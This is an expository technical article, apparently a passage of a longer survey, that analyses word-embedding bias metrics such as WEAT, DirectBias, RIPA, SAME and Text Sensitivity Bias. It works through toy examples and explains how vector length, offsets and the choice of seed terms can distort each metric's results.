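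Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used distances instead of angles to follow stereotypes through the twentieth century. They average the vectors of each group's terms to get *v*₁ and *v*₂, then add up the differences in distance over a list *M* of neutral words:

$$\text{relative norm distance} = \sum_{v \in M} \left( \|v - v_1\| - \|v - v_2\| \right)$$

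A positive total means the words are, on the whole, closer to the second group. The toy vector for "nurse" is 0.894 from "man" and 0.358 from "woman", so it adds about 0.54 to the total when "woman" is the second group.

The squared distance between two unit vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine. When Garg and colleagues replaced distances with cosines, the two versions correlated at 0.973 to 0.999 across eight comparisons, and they concluded that the choice makes no difference.

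That holds for ranking concepts, but a correlation doesn't change when every concept shifts by the same amount, and averaging the term vectors can cause such a shift. The average of several different unit vectors is shorter than 1, and it gets shorter as the vectors spread out. Suppose the averages *v*₁ and *v*₂ have lengths 0.6 and 0.8, and a concept has an inner product of 0.3 with both. Its average cosine with each group's terms is 0.3, so its lean is zero. But its distances from *v*₁ and *v*₂ are 0.87 and 1.02, which makes it look closer to the first group, whose terms are more varied. The shift seems to have been small for gender in the Google News embedding, where occupations with similar numbers of men and women scored near zero.

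With three groups, Garg and colleagues compared a word's distance from one group with its average distance from the other two. This method can associate a word with two groups at once. For example, "mason" was among the ten occupations closest to Hispanic surnames and the ten closest to White surnames, presumably because it was far from the Asian surnames.

### Why a difference in cosines is a projection

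The lean in WEAT looks like an alternative to projecting onto an attribute direction, but the two are nearly the same calculation. For unit vectors, cosines are inner products, and the average of several inner products with *w* equals one inner product with the average vector. Writing *ā* and *b̄* for the averages of the two sets of terms:

$$s(w, A, B) = w \cdot \bar{a} - w \cdot \bar{b} = w \cdot (\bar{a} - \bar{b}) = \|\bar{a} - \bar{b}\| \times \text{proj}_{\bar{a} - \bar{b}}(w)$$

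The lean is therefore the concept's projection onto the difference between the group averages, multiplied by the length of that difference. For "woman" and "man" alone, this gives 1.2 × 0.28 = 0.336. With "she" and "he" added, the averages are (0.7, −0.7) and (0.7, 0.7). Their difference has length 1.4, so the lean is 1.4 × 0.28 = 0.392. Both values match the earlier results.

So anyone who runs WEAT is using an attribute direction, the difference of group averages, even without building one.

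Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, a documentation page still marked as work in progress, applies the same algebra to the two sets of concepts. With averages in place of sums, the numerator of the effect size becomes:

$$(\bar{x} - \bar{y}) \cdot (\bar{a} - \bar{b})$$

WEAT thus measures how closely two directions align, such as the one from arts to maths and the one from female to male, whereas DirectBias uses only one direction. Swapping the concepts and the terms leaves WEAT's numerator unchanged, because an inner product is the same in either order. Caliskan and colleagues, for example, used gendered names as the concepts in their career test but gendered words as the terms in their maths test. Which set serves as the concepts does affect the effect size and the p-value, because the standard deviation and the permutations involve only the concept words.

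Most of the disagreement between these scores comes from what they divide by and how they combine several concepts:

| Score | What happens to the lengths or the spread | How it combines concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Lean in WEAT | Removes the concept's length, keeps the distance between the groups | Scores one concept |
| Cosine with the direction | Removes both | Scores one concept |
| RIPA | Keeps the concept's length, removes the distance between the groups | Scores one concept |
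| WEFAT | Divides by the spread of one concept's cosines | Scores one concept |
| WEAT effect size | Divides by the spread of leans across concepts | Subtracts one set's average from the other's |
| DirectBias | Removes both | Averages the scores, ignoring their signs |

The directions can differ as well, since RIPA and DirectBias use the first principal component when there are several pairs.

### An effect size is not an amount of bias

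Dividing by the spread of the leans has an odd consequence when each set contains one concept. If the leans are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the numerator of the effect size is their difference, and the standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them:

$$d = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{|s_1 - s_2| / 2} = \pm 2$$

Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the effect size is then always at its maximum in one direction or the other, however small the similarities are. (Software that divides by *n* − 1 to calculate the standard deviation would always return ±1.41 instead.) The effect size was 2.0 in two of their tests, although the leans of "dog" and "cat" differed by only 0.001 and those of "door" and "curtain" by 0.071. They had picked the terms to produce such results, but any other terms would also have given 2 or −2, except in an exact tie.

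They also describe the results as highly significant, with p-values of 0. This part of the criticism is weaker because two words can be divided in only two ways, so the p-value has to be 0 or 0.5, and neither value is evidence.

Published tests use more words than this, but they still have a milder form of the problem. If both concepts in one set have leans of 0.02 and both in the other have leans of 0.01, the effect size is 2, because the leans within each set are identical. If the leans are instead 0.40 and 0.10 in one set and −0.10 and −0.40 in the other, the gap between the averages is 50 times larger, but the effect size drops to 1.71 because the leans within each set vary.

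Schröder and colleagues found this in DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, when they compared two selections of stereotypically male and female job titles. The selection in which the two groups were more clearly separated had the lower effect size.

The usual labels for effect sizes do not apply to WEAT either. Psychologists conventionally call values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large, but those labels are for Cohen's *d*, which usually divides by the variation within the groups and has no upper limit. WEAT divides by the variation among all the concepts, which includes the gap between the two sets, so its effect size can't exceed 2. Near that limit, a small increase in effect size reflects a much larger increase in the gap relative to the variation within the groups. If the standard deviation is calculated over all *n* words, WEAT effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.81 correspond to gaps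 of about 2.3 and 4.3 within-group standard deviations.

Researchers have nevertheless kept treating effect sizes as quantities. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) calculates one for each layer of BERT and reports the average. An effect size of 1.5 counts equally in every layer, even if the underlying differences in similarity are ten times larger in one layer than in another.

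Very large differences in effect size can still be informative. Schröder and colleagues obtained high values when the two groups of jobs were almost separable, and low ones in the original GPT, where the groups' leans overlapped. They recommend using WEAT to confirm that a stereotype exists, always reporting the p-value, but advise against using it to measure how strong the stereotype is. Such a test also can't prove that a model is unbiased. This reading seems right, and it would help if researchers also published the plain difference between the average leans, which shows whether a large effect size comes from large leans or tiny ones.

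### Comparability and trustworthiness

The plain difference fails comparability, the first of two requirements that Schröder and colleagues set for a bias score. Comparability requires that the highest and lowest possible scores not depend on the sensitive terms. The maximum lean of a single concept is the length of *ā* − *b̄*, which does depend on them. Adding "she" and "he" to the term sets therefore raised the lean of "nurse" from 0.336 to 0.392, although neither its vector nor the direction had changed.

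The same thing can happen between models. Using 25 pairs of gender terms, Schröder and colleagues report lengths from 0.198 in DistilRoBERTa to 5.206 in XLNet. The XLNet figure can't come from unit vectors, since the averages of two sets of unit vectors are never more than 2 apart. It probably reflects the length of XLNet's vectors as well as the distance between the groups, so the range overstates the problem for cosine scores. But the algebra doesn't depend on these figures, so a raw lean of 0.1 in one model could be relatively larger than 0.2 in another.

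The second requirement is trustworthiness: a score may take its "no bias" value only if every concept in the set is equally similar to every group. A single concept's lean meets this requirement because it is zero exactly when the average similarities are equal. The WEAT effect size does not meet it, because leans in the two sets can cancel. If the leans are 0.30 and 0.10 in both *X* and *Y*, the effect size is 0 even though all four concepts lean the same way. If all the leans are identical, the standard deviation is zero and the effect size is undefined, even when every lean is zero, which should be the simplest case to score.

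WEAT's null hypothesis is that two sets of concepts do not differ in their associations, so an effect size of 0 is correct in the first case. Researchers go wrong when they treat the effect size as a measure of bias in the whole embedding.

DirectBias satisfies comparability, since it always runs from 0 to 1, but it fails trustworthiness because of the principal component problem described earlier. In that counterexample, the word on the horizontal axis has a large lean but scores 0, which is plainly wrong. The maximum score for the word on the vertical axis is easier to defend. That word is neutral only on average, because it is much closer to the group A term in one pair and much closer to the group C term in the other, and someone could count these opposite leans as bias.

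When Schröder and colleagues built a gender direction from 25 word pairs in BERT, the first principal component mostly reflected just two pairs that differed a lot from the others. Without those two, the component represented the remaining 23 pairs better. They suggest checking how well the component agrees with the individual pairs before using it.

Meeting the comparability requirement guarantees only that two scores have the same range, which is necessary for comparing them but not sufficient. The effect size meets the requirement, but it can be 2 for leans of almost any size.

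*The SAME score* proposes a measure that meets both requirements. It divides each lean by the length of *ā* − *b̄*, which leaves the cosine between the concept and the difference vector, and then averages the absolute values over a set *W* of concepts:

$$\text{SAME}(W) = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{w \in W} \frac{|s(w, A, B)|}{\|\bar{a} - \bar{b}\|} = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{w \in W} |\cos(w, \bar{a} - \bar{b})|$$

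"Nurse" scores 0.28 with either set of toy terms. Opposite leans can't cancel because SAME takes absolute values before averaging. In effect, SAME is DirectBias with *c* = 1, using the difference of group averages instead of the first principal component.

The division that makes SAME comparable also removes the effect of the length of *ā* − *b̄*. If a model barely distinguishes the two groups of terms, this vector is short and may be mostly noise, but SAME treats it like any other direction. Like DirectBias, SAME needs a baseline from random directions or unrelated words.

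### Skew and stereotype

Like DirectBias, SAME discards the signs, so *The SAME score* adds two measures that keep them. Skew, the average of the signed scores, is large when the concepts as a whole lean towards one group. Stereotype, the standard deviation of the signed scores, is large when different concepts lean towards different groups or lean by very different amounts.

Here are four invented sets of signed scores, each with two concepts in *X* and two in *Y*:

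| Scores in *X* | Scores in *Y* | Skew | Stereotype | SAME | WEAT effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.20, 0.20 | −0.20, −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.20, −0.20 | 0.20, −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.02, 0.02 | −0.02, −0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2 |

In the second row, every concept has a lean of 0.20 one way or the other, but the average is zero, so the average alone would suggest a neutral embedding. The third row has the same four scores grouped differently, and the WEAT effect size falls from 2 to 0. WEAT detects a stereotype only if the researcher has guessed which concepts belong together, while the standard deviation doesn't depend on that guess. In the fourth row, the concepts lean a tenth as much as in the second, but the effect size is the same.

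Skew is the harder of the two to interpret because it depends on zero being the neutral point. Anything that brings one group's terms closer to all concepts will shift every score by a similar amount and look like skew. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that a difference in how often the two groups' terms occur can do this in word2vec and GloVe. A uniform shift leaves the standard deviation unchanged and cancels out of WEAT's numerator, which subtracts one concept set's scores from the other's. WEAT therefore cannot detect skew, but it also avoids some false positives.

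## Text Sensitivity Bias: subtracting a sensitive term from a concept

Text Sensitivity Bias (TSB) compares a concept with one sensitive term at a time, whereas WEAT and its relatives compare it with two groups at once. The score comes from a May 2025 study of vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The study mainly traced how the models use information in photographs of people, and TSB was a supplementary test of whether the models' vectors for words already show a bias.

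To calculate it, a researcher runs a neutral concept such as "nurse" through the model and takes a hidden vector, *h*ₙ, from inside the network. The same procedure for a sensitive term such as "woman" gives *h*ₛ. The researcher then subtracts the term's vector from the concept's and measures how far the concept's vector has turned:

$$\text{TSB} = 1 - \cos(h_n,\; h_n - h_s)$$

If the subtraction hardly changes the direction of *h*ₙ, the cosine is close to 1 and TSB is close to 0. If it changes the direction a lot, TSB is high, which is supposed to indicate that the concept and the term are closely associated. Repeating the calculation with "man" gives a second score, and the lean is the difference between the two.

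With the toy vectors, nurse − woman = (0.16, 0.32), which has a cosine of 0.179 with "nurse", so TSB is 0.821. For "man", nurse − man = (0.16, −0.88), the cosine is 0.447 and TSB is 0.553. TSB is 0.268 higher for "woman", so "nurse" leans towards "woman".

### Where the subtraction comes from

The idea of subtracting a vector to remove a property comes from work on multilingual models. In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) hypothesised that a sentence's vector is the sum of a part that identifies its language and a part that carries its meaning. They estimated the language part by averaging the vectors of many sentences in that language, then subtracted this average, or centroid, from each sentence's vector. In multilingual BERT, this reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying a sentence's language, out of 73, from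 96% to 85%, which shows that the subtraction removed some information about language but far from all of it.

Xu, Li and Xiong (2023), in *Language Representation Projection*, used the idea to help models recall facts in languages other than English. When the model received a question in Chinese, for example, they subtracted the average Chinese vector at one layer and added the average English one:

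$$\hat{h} = h - v_{\text{Chinese}} + v_{\text{English}}$$

They reversed the swap at a later layer so that the model could answer in Chinese. Average accuracy across the non-English languages rose from 18.0% to 21.7% in BLOOM, but only from 20.0% to 20.6% in multilingual BERT. Both models scored about 35% in English.

TSB uses the same subtraction as Xu and colleagues, but without the features that made it reasonable. They subtracted an average over many sentences, in which the differences between individual sentences mostly cancel out, whereas TSB subtracts the vector of a single term. The vector for "woman" presumably reflects gender, but also adulthood, being human and being a singular noun, and subtracting it from "nurse" removes all of these.

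TSB also subtracts a sensitive term without adding its counterpart, so whatever the two terms share stays in the score. A full swap for gender would subtract "woman" and add "man", which would cancel the shared part, as an attribute direction does.

### Four LLaVA models and 51 kinds of people

The TSB researchers tested versions 1.5 and 1.6 of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, each with either 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They took their concepts from *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), a set of 32,000 labelled photographs assembled to test computer vision. FACET's annotators assigned the people in the photographs to 52 classes, such as hairdresser and guitarist. The researchers used 51 of these classes and called them occupations, although they include "patient", "student" and "backpacker".

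The sensitive attributes also follow FACET: male and female for gender; young, middle-aged and older for age; and light, medium and dark for skin tone. Gustafson and colleagues designed these categories for judging people's appearance in photographs. Their middle age group runs from about 25 to 65, and they recorded skin tone on a scale of ten shades. The categories work less well as words, because "light", "medium" and "dark" have many uses unrelated to skin.

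On gender, "nurse", "dancer" and "cheerleader" leaned female across the models, while "boatman", "electrician" and "referee" leaned male. "Electrician" and "referee" are more convincing examples than "boatman", whose male lean is unsurprising because it contains the word "man". The age results for three of the four models list "boater" instead, which would have been better here too.

Agreement among the four models is weaker evidence than it might seem. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which is an existing language model, Vicuna 1.5, trained further to work with images. A text-only test of LLaVA-1.5 therefore measures a modified Vicuna, and two sizes of the same model family are likely to share many associations.

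The LLaVA models are also old by now, but newer models can still show gender bias in their output. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) tested the output of 20 models, including LLaVA-1.6. Each model was given a photograph of a face, presented as the user's own, and asked for a story about an imaginary person. The paper scored how much the characters' occupations and personalities varied with the user's apparent gender, from 0 (no difference) to 100. The smaller LLaVA-1.6 scored 47.8 and the 13-billion-parameter version scored 31.5. GPT-5 scored 14.5, but InternVL3.5-14B, an open model newer than LLaVA, scored 48.0. These scores measure differences between stories, not where the models' vectors lie.

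Anyone repeating the TSB test would have to guess several details. The researchers do not say which layer the vectors came from, how they combined the tokens of a word that the model splits, or whether they entered a bare word or a sentence. They do list layers for their image analysis (10 to 12 in the smaller models, 10 to 14 in the larger ones). Xu and colleagues, by contrast, describe their pooling and report their layers, such as layers 4 and 10 of multilingual BERT for Chinese.

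### A cosine on a different scale

This interpretation of TSB is derived from its definition alone and is not a finding of the LLaVA study. The origin, the tip of the concept's vector and the tip of the term's vector form a triangle. TSB depends on the angle at the concept's tip, whereas ordinary cosine similarity depends on the angle at the origin.

If the two vectors have the same length, two sides of the triangle are equal and either angle determines the other. Writing *c* for the cosine similarity between concept and term:

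$$\text{TSB} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1 - c}{2}}$$

In this case TSB ranks terms exactly as cosine similarity does. It is 0 when the vectors point in opposite directions and approaches 1 as they come together. (For identical vectors it is undefined, because the difference has no direction.)

When two vectors of equal length are at a right angle, their cosine similarity is 0 and TSB is 0.293. A score of 0.3 between such vectors therefore means almost no association with the term, though it may look like a modest one.

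The same gap in cosine also produces a larger TSB lean when the concept is similar to both terms. Raising the cosine from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.036 to TSB, whereas raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.093. "Nurse" has cosines of 0.936 and 0.600 with the toy terms, which gives a TSB lean of 0.268. If the cosines were 0.336 and 0, the gap would be the same, but the lean would be only 0.131. A change that brought both groups' terms closer to every concept would therefore inflate TSB leans even if it favoured neither group.

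This happens because TSB subtracts a term from each concept, so each concept has its own difference vector. TSB does not project concepts onto a shared direction from one group to the other. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) used a shared direction to study the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It built one female–male direction from gendered words and took the inner product of each name's vector with that direction, before and after the text mentioned an occupation. The direction was the same for every name, so the results were at least on a common scale.

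### How vector length can reverse a lean

Hidden vectors need not have equal lengths, and the definition of TSB has no step that equalises them. Let *r* be the length of the term's vector divided by the length of the concept's. The cosine inside the score then becomes:

$$\cos(h_n,\; h_n - h_s) = \frac{1 - rc}{\sqrt{1 + r^2 - 2rc}}$$

With *r* = 1, this reduces to the square root in the previous formula. Other values of *r* give very different scores for the same angle:

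| Cosine similarity of concept and term | TSB if *r* = 0.6 | TSB if *r* = 1 | TSB if *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | 0.293 | 0.445 |
| 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.408 | 0.641 |
| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.553 | 0.917 |
| 0.9 | 0.131 | 0.776 | 1.472 |

In every row, a longer term gets a higher score. This is easy to understand, since subtracting a longer vector moves the concept further.

The column for *r* = 0.6 is more troubling because the score rises until the cosine reaches 0.6 and then falls. A term with a cosine of 0.9 therefore scores lower than one at a right angle to the concept. Whenever the term's vector is shorter than the concept's, TSB peaks where *c* equals *r* and then falls as similarity increases. If a shorter term points in exactly the same direction as the concept, subtracting it shortens the concept's vector without turning it, so TSB is 0, the score that should indicate no association.

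Changing the length of one vector can reverse the result in the toy example. Making "man" 50% longer moves it from (0.8, 0.6) to (1.2, 0.9). Its direction and its cosine with "nurse" (0.600) stay the same, but its TSB rises from 0.553 to 0.917, above the 0.821 for "woman", so "nurse" now appears to lean male. Lengthening "man" by just over a third would be enough to reverse the result.

Changing the concept's length can also reverse the lean. If "nurse" becomes twice as long and the terms stay the same, TSB falls to 0.051 for "woman" and 0.132 for "man". This failure is odder, because the length of "nurse" favours neither group. RIPA also depends on the concept's length, but changing that length can't reverse its sign.

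How much this matters in practice depends on how much the lengths vary. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the lengths of hidden vectors were tightly concentrated in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and more tightly in models with more numbers per vector. If that held for the words in a TSB test, *r* would be close to 1 and the score would be close to a rescaled cosine. But the paper averaged its measurements over layers and used 40 prompts per model, so the result may not apply to comparisons of single words.

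Single words raise a particular difficulty because the first position in a text is unusual. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, found that the vector at this position is far longer than the others in GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. In LLaMA, other tokens placed first had very long vectors too, not just the special marker that normally opens a text. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in several later Llama models and in the Phi-3 and Qwen2 families. It also reports that a model's unusually long vectors all point in nearly the same direction.

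Suppose a researcher enters "nurse" and "woman" each on its own, without an opening marker. Both vectors could point mostly in the direction that first tokens share, giving a cosine close to 1 whatever the words mean. Adding the marker moves the problem to the marker's vector, which would still dominate an average that included it.

TSB is least stable in this region. At a cosine of 0.99, it is 0.35 if the term's vector is 10% shorter than the concept's and 1.50 if it is 10% longer. The input format and pooling method could therefore decide the result, so their absence from the study is a serious omission.

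The published scores hint that the vectors differ in length. In the 13-billion LLaVA-1.5, "nurse" scored 0.2642 with "medium" skin tone. If the vectors were equally long, this score would require a cosine of about −0.08, meaning that they point slightly away from each other. That is possible, but a score below 0.293 can also occur at an angle of 90° or less if the term's vector is shorter than the concept's. At exactly 90°, a vector about 8% shorter would produce this score. Publishing the vector lengths alongside TSB would settle the question and require only one extra column.

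### "Young" and "dark" beat the alternatives almost everywhere

The full results for age and skin tone reveal another problem. They cover 12 occupations for each model, and the selection differs somewhat from model to model. These are some of the age scores for the smaller LLaVA-1.5, with the average for all 12 occupations:

| Occupation | Young | Middle-aged | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.3730 | 0.3286 | 0.3330 |
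| Fireman | 0.4199 | 0.3726 | 0.3960 |
| Backpacker | 0.4482 | 0.4175 | 0.4023 |
| Farmer | 0.5300 | 0.4521 | 0.4844 |
| Motorcyclist | 0.4448 | 0.4058 | 0.3804 |
| Average of 12 | 0.457 | 0.403 | 0.414 |

"Young" has the highest score in every row and for the seven occupations not shown here. The smaller LLaVA-1.6 has the same pattern for all 12 of its occupations. In both larger models, "young" scores higher than "middle-aged" for all 12 occupations. These include "judge", with 0.4023 for "young" and 0.3618 for "middle-aged", although a stereotype of judges as young seems unlikely.

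The skin tone scores are even more uniform. In both LLaVA-1.5 models, "dark" has the highest score and "medium" the lowest for all 12 occupations. The same order appears in the LLaVA-1.6 models, for example for "nurse" and "sculptor". This suggests that the scores don't reflect a preference for lighter or darker people, since such a preference should usually put "medium" between "light" and "dark".

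In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the gap between "dark" and "medium" ranges only from 0.035 to 0.047 across occupations. A gap this constant has little to do with what the occupations mean and looks like a common offset, the part of a sensitive term's score that is the same for every concept. The age scores are more likely to reflect real differences between occupations. "Young" scores 0.054 higher than "middle-aged" on average, but the difference ranges from 0.031 for "backpacker" to 0.078 for "farmer".

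Such an offset could come from unequal vector lengths or from a component that "young" or "dark" shares with words in general. The TSB scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

They also can't rule out that the models do associate work of all kinds with youth, which would be a real skew. A simple control would be to score the same age terms against unrelated words such as "gravel" and "Tuesday". If "young" also outscores "middle-aged" and "older" there, its lead for occupations is not evidence that the models associate work with youth.

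Common offsets also cause problems for formal definitions of bias. Schröder and colleagues extend the idea of a lean to more than two groups by calling a neutral concept biased if it is more similar to any one group's terms than to another's. Applied to cosines with a similar offset, this definition would make every occupation biased towards the same group. That result is literally true of the vectors and may matter to a system that ranks texts by raw similarity, but it doesn't distinguish an association specific to judges from one that judges share with unrelated concepts such as gravel.

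The gender results are less vulnerable to a constant offset. An offset in favour of "female" would shift every occupation the same way, but "nurse" and "electrician" leaned in opposite directions.

### Subtracting the averages

Removing a common offset can greatly change a similarity score. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared sentences across pairs of languages in InternVL, a family of vision-language models. Sentences with unrelated meanings had an average cosine of 0.6451. After the researchers subtracted each language's centroid, as Libovický and colleagues had done, that average fell to 0.0006, and the margin between matching and unrelated sentences grew from 0.18 to 0.66. Nearly all of the similarity between unrelated sentences had come from the offset, which had also masked much of the difference between matching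 sentences and unrelated ones.

A similar correction works on a table of scores. Double centring subtracts each concept's average and each term's average, then adds back the overall average, which would otherwise be subtracted twice:

$$\text{centred score} = \text{score} - \text{concept average} - \text{term average} + \text{overall average}$$

Take "farmer" and "motorcyclist" from the age scores above:

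| | Young | Middle-aged | Older | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 0.5300 | 0.4521 | 0.4844 | 0.4888 |
| Motorcyclist | 0.4448 | 0.4058 | 0.3804 | 0.4103 |
| Average | 0.4874 | 0.4290 | 0.4324 | 0.4496 |

Judged by the raw scores, both occupations lean young, and "farmer" is the younger of the two. But "farmer" also has the higher score for the other two ages, so its high score for "young" is partly a matter of scoring highly with everything. For "farmer" and "older", the centred score is:

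0.4844 − 0.4888 − 0.4324 + 0.4496 = 0.0128

The complete set is:

| | Young | Middle-aged | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 0.003 | −0.016 | 0.013 |
| Motorcyclist | −0.003 | 0.016 | −0.013 |

Compared with each other, "farmer" leans older and "motorcyclist" leans middle-aged, and the apparent association of both with youth almost disappears. The rows mirror each other because, with only two occupations, any score above average for one must be below average for the other.

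The result depends on which occupations are averaged. With all 12 occupations from the same model, the centred scores for "young", "middle-aged" and "older" are 0.009, −0.015 and 0.007 for "farmer", and 0.002, 0.017 and −0.019 for "motorcyclist". "Motorcyclist" still scores highest for "middle-aged" and lowest for "older". "Farmer" still scores lowest for "middle-aged", but now scores slightly higher for "young" than for "older". Differences this small could easily be noise, particularly as each age group has only one label.

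For cosines between vectors of length 1, double centring has an exact geometric meaning. If *w* is a concept, *t* is a term, and *w̄* and *t̄* are the averages of all the concepts and all the terms:

$$(w - \bar{w}) \cdot (t - \bar{t}) = w \cdot t - w \cdot \bar{t} - \bar{w} \cdot t + \bar{w} \cdot \bar{t}$$

The left-hand side is the inner product after subtracting from each vector the mean of its set, and the right-hand side is the double-centred cosine. So centring the table of cosines removes the same shared components as centring the vectors.

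The correction is only approximate for TSB, because the same shift in cosine adds more to some concepts' scores than to others, and the length of a term's vector affects each concept's score by a different amount. It would be cleaner to scale the vectors to length 1, calculate the cosines and centre those. There would then be little reason to use TSB, since with equal lengths it contains the same information as the cosine on a less convenient scale.

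Double centring also removes any real skew. If a model associated every occupation with young people, that association would be part of the average for "young" and would be subtracted with it. To preserve it, a researcher could use words unrelated to people, such as "gravel", to estimate each term's offset, and subtract that estimate instead.

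## How the choice of sensitive terms changes the result

For any of these scores, a researcher must choose words to stand for each group, and that choice can decide which way a concept leans. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed this by comparing "door" with "curtain". They ran WEAT with one word in each set, so the test statistic is the lean of "door" minus the lean of "curtain". It is positive when "door" leans further than "curtain" towards the first term in the row.

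| Terms | Test statistic | More male |
|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | door |
| girlish, boyish | −0.042 | door |
| woman, man | 0.071 | curtain |

Ethayarajh and colleagues count the result for "girlish" and "boyish" as inconclusive because its p-value is 0.5. But with one word in each set, a p-value of 0.5 reflects only the order of the terms. So "door" is more male by two of the three pairs and more female by the pair with the largest statistic.

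The "man" to "woman" direction evidently differs enough from the "masculine" to "feminine" direction to reverse the order of "door" and "curtain".

The researchers picked their terms to produce contradictions, and some choices are odd. For example, a bow tie comes out as more female than a corsage when the terms are "girly" and "masculine", which aren't opposites. This shows that reversals are possible, but not how often they happen with terms chosen in good faith.

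### Ten standard pairs, 320 professions

In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 professions in the Google News embedding, using each of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten gender pairs separately. They compared four measures: the projection behind DirectBias, WEAT's score for a single word, RIPA, and the Neighbourhood Bias Metric (NBM). NBM takes a word's 100 nearest neighbours among about 26,000 gender-neutral words and is the share that lean male minus the share that lean female. With a single pair of terms, the DirectBias projection and the WEAT score are equal, so the four measures give three distinct scores.

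Zhang and colleagues treated each pair as a judge who labels every profession male or female, and measured the judges' agreement with Fleiss' kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If half of all the labels are male and half female, two judges will agree 50% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.45 means they agree about 73% of the time.

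| Score | Kappa across the ten pairs | Agreement, if labels split evenly | Changes of pair that moved the score substantially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 0.45 | 73% | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 71% | 66% |
| NBM | 0.29 | 65% | 71% |

"Substantially" here means by at least one standard deviation of the scores of 48,088 common words. The lean and RIPA each gave the same direction of bias with all ten pairs for only about a quarter of the professions. For the rest, a researcher could report either a male or a female bias, depending on which pair they picked from a standard list.

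For "professor", the direction and size of the score changed with the pair of sensitive terms. The pattern of changes also differed among "professor", "professors", "Professor" and "PROFESSOR". Under RIPA, "surgeon" leaned male with she–he but female with woman–man. "Surgeons" leaned female with she–he, although people do not hold opposite stereotypes about one surgeon and several surgeons.

Capitalizing the gender terms also changes the result. Agreement on the lean had a kappa of 0.65 between she–he and She–He, but only 0.03 between gal–guy and Gal–Guy, presumably because "Guy" and "Gal" are also names.

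Zhang and colleagues then tested 13 pairs of animal words whose gender is not in dispute, such as "hen" and "rooster". The lean with she–he classified 20 of the 26 words correctly, while the lean with female–male classified 14 correctly, one more than half. Some of the errors are excusable, since "lion" and "dog" can refer to either sex. The scores did worse on 58 trait words, such as "assertive" and "compassionate", that a well-known psychological inventory from the 1970s classes as desirable in men or in women. Kappa averaged below 0.2 for every score. It was close to chance for woman–man but reached about 0.45 for mother–father. Traits like "tender" probably appear more often in writing about parents than in writing about men and women in general.

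### Why RIPA is not immune

Ethayarajh and colleagues count robustness to the choice of word pair as an advantage of RIPA, which projects an unnormalised vector onto a unit direction. They argue that defining gender by king–queen instead of man–woman would make a negligible difference. When Zhang and colleagues made this substitution, 91 of the 320 professions (28%) switched between male and female bias.

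The argument for robustness holds only if the pairs have roughly the same difference vector, and they don't. Across the ten standard pairs, the difference vectors had an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, which corresponds to an angle of 60° and is far from the same direction. The pairs clearly share something, though, because the cosine for differences between random words in the embedding averaged 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

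The angle gives a rough idea of how many reversals to expect. If two directions are θ degrees apart, a randomly oriented vector has projections of opposite sign on them with probability θ/180, which is one in three at 60°. The professions reversed slightly less often than this, but no formula that relies on the sign of a projection onto one pair's direction could reduce reversals much further unless the pairs' directions were closer together.

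For any given pair, RIPA and the lean usually gave the same direction (average kappa 0.83), so choosing between these two formulas matters much less than choosing the pair.

Counting sign changes somewhat overstates the problem. A profession with almost no lean can change sign when its score moves only from 0.01 to −0.01. Zero is also in a different place for each pair of sensitive terms, so switching pairs can change the sign of many professions' scores at once without changing their order. A claim that "nurse" leans further towards "female" than "engineer" does should therefore hold across pairs more often than a claim that "surgeon" leans male.

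### Where published lists come from

If the result depends on the terms, it matters who chose them and why. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 term sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. ("Seed" is another name for a term in such a set.) Many papers drew on several sources:

| Source of terms | Papers, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| The text under study | 7 |
| Earlier research on bias | 7 |
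| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 |
| The researchers' own selection | 5 |
| Dictionaries and other word collections | 3 |
| Crowd workers | 2 |
| Population data, such as the US census | 2 |

Reusing a list of sensitive terms makes studies easier to compare, but a list that worked on one body of text may not suit another. Terms can be rare or have a different meaning in the new text, and names from the US census may work poorly for articles by people from outside the US.

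Some lists also contain the prejudices that researchers want to measure. One list of "unpleasant" words includes "divorce", "jail" and "poverty". A group that the news often mentions alongside poverty would score as unpleasant on this list even if the coverage were sympathetic. A list for ugliness includes "fat", "chubby" and "wrinkled", and one for domestic work includes "mom".

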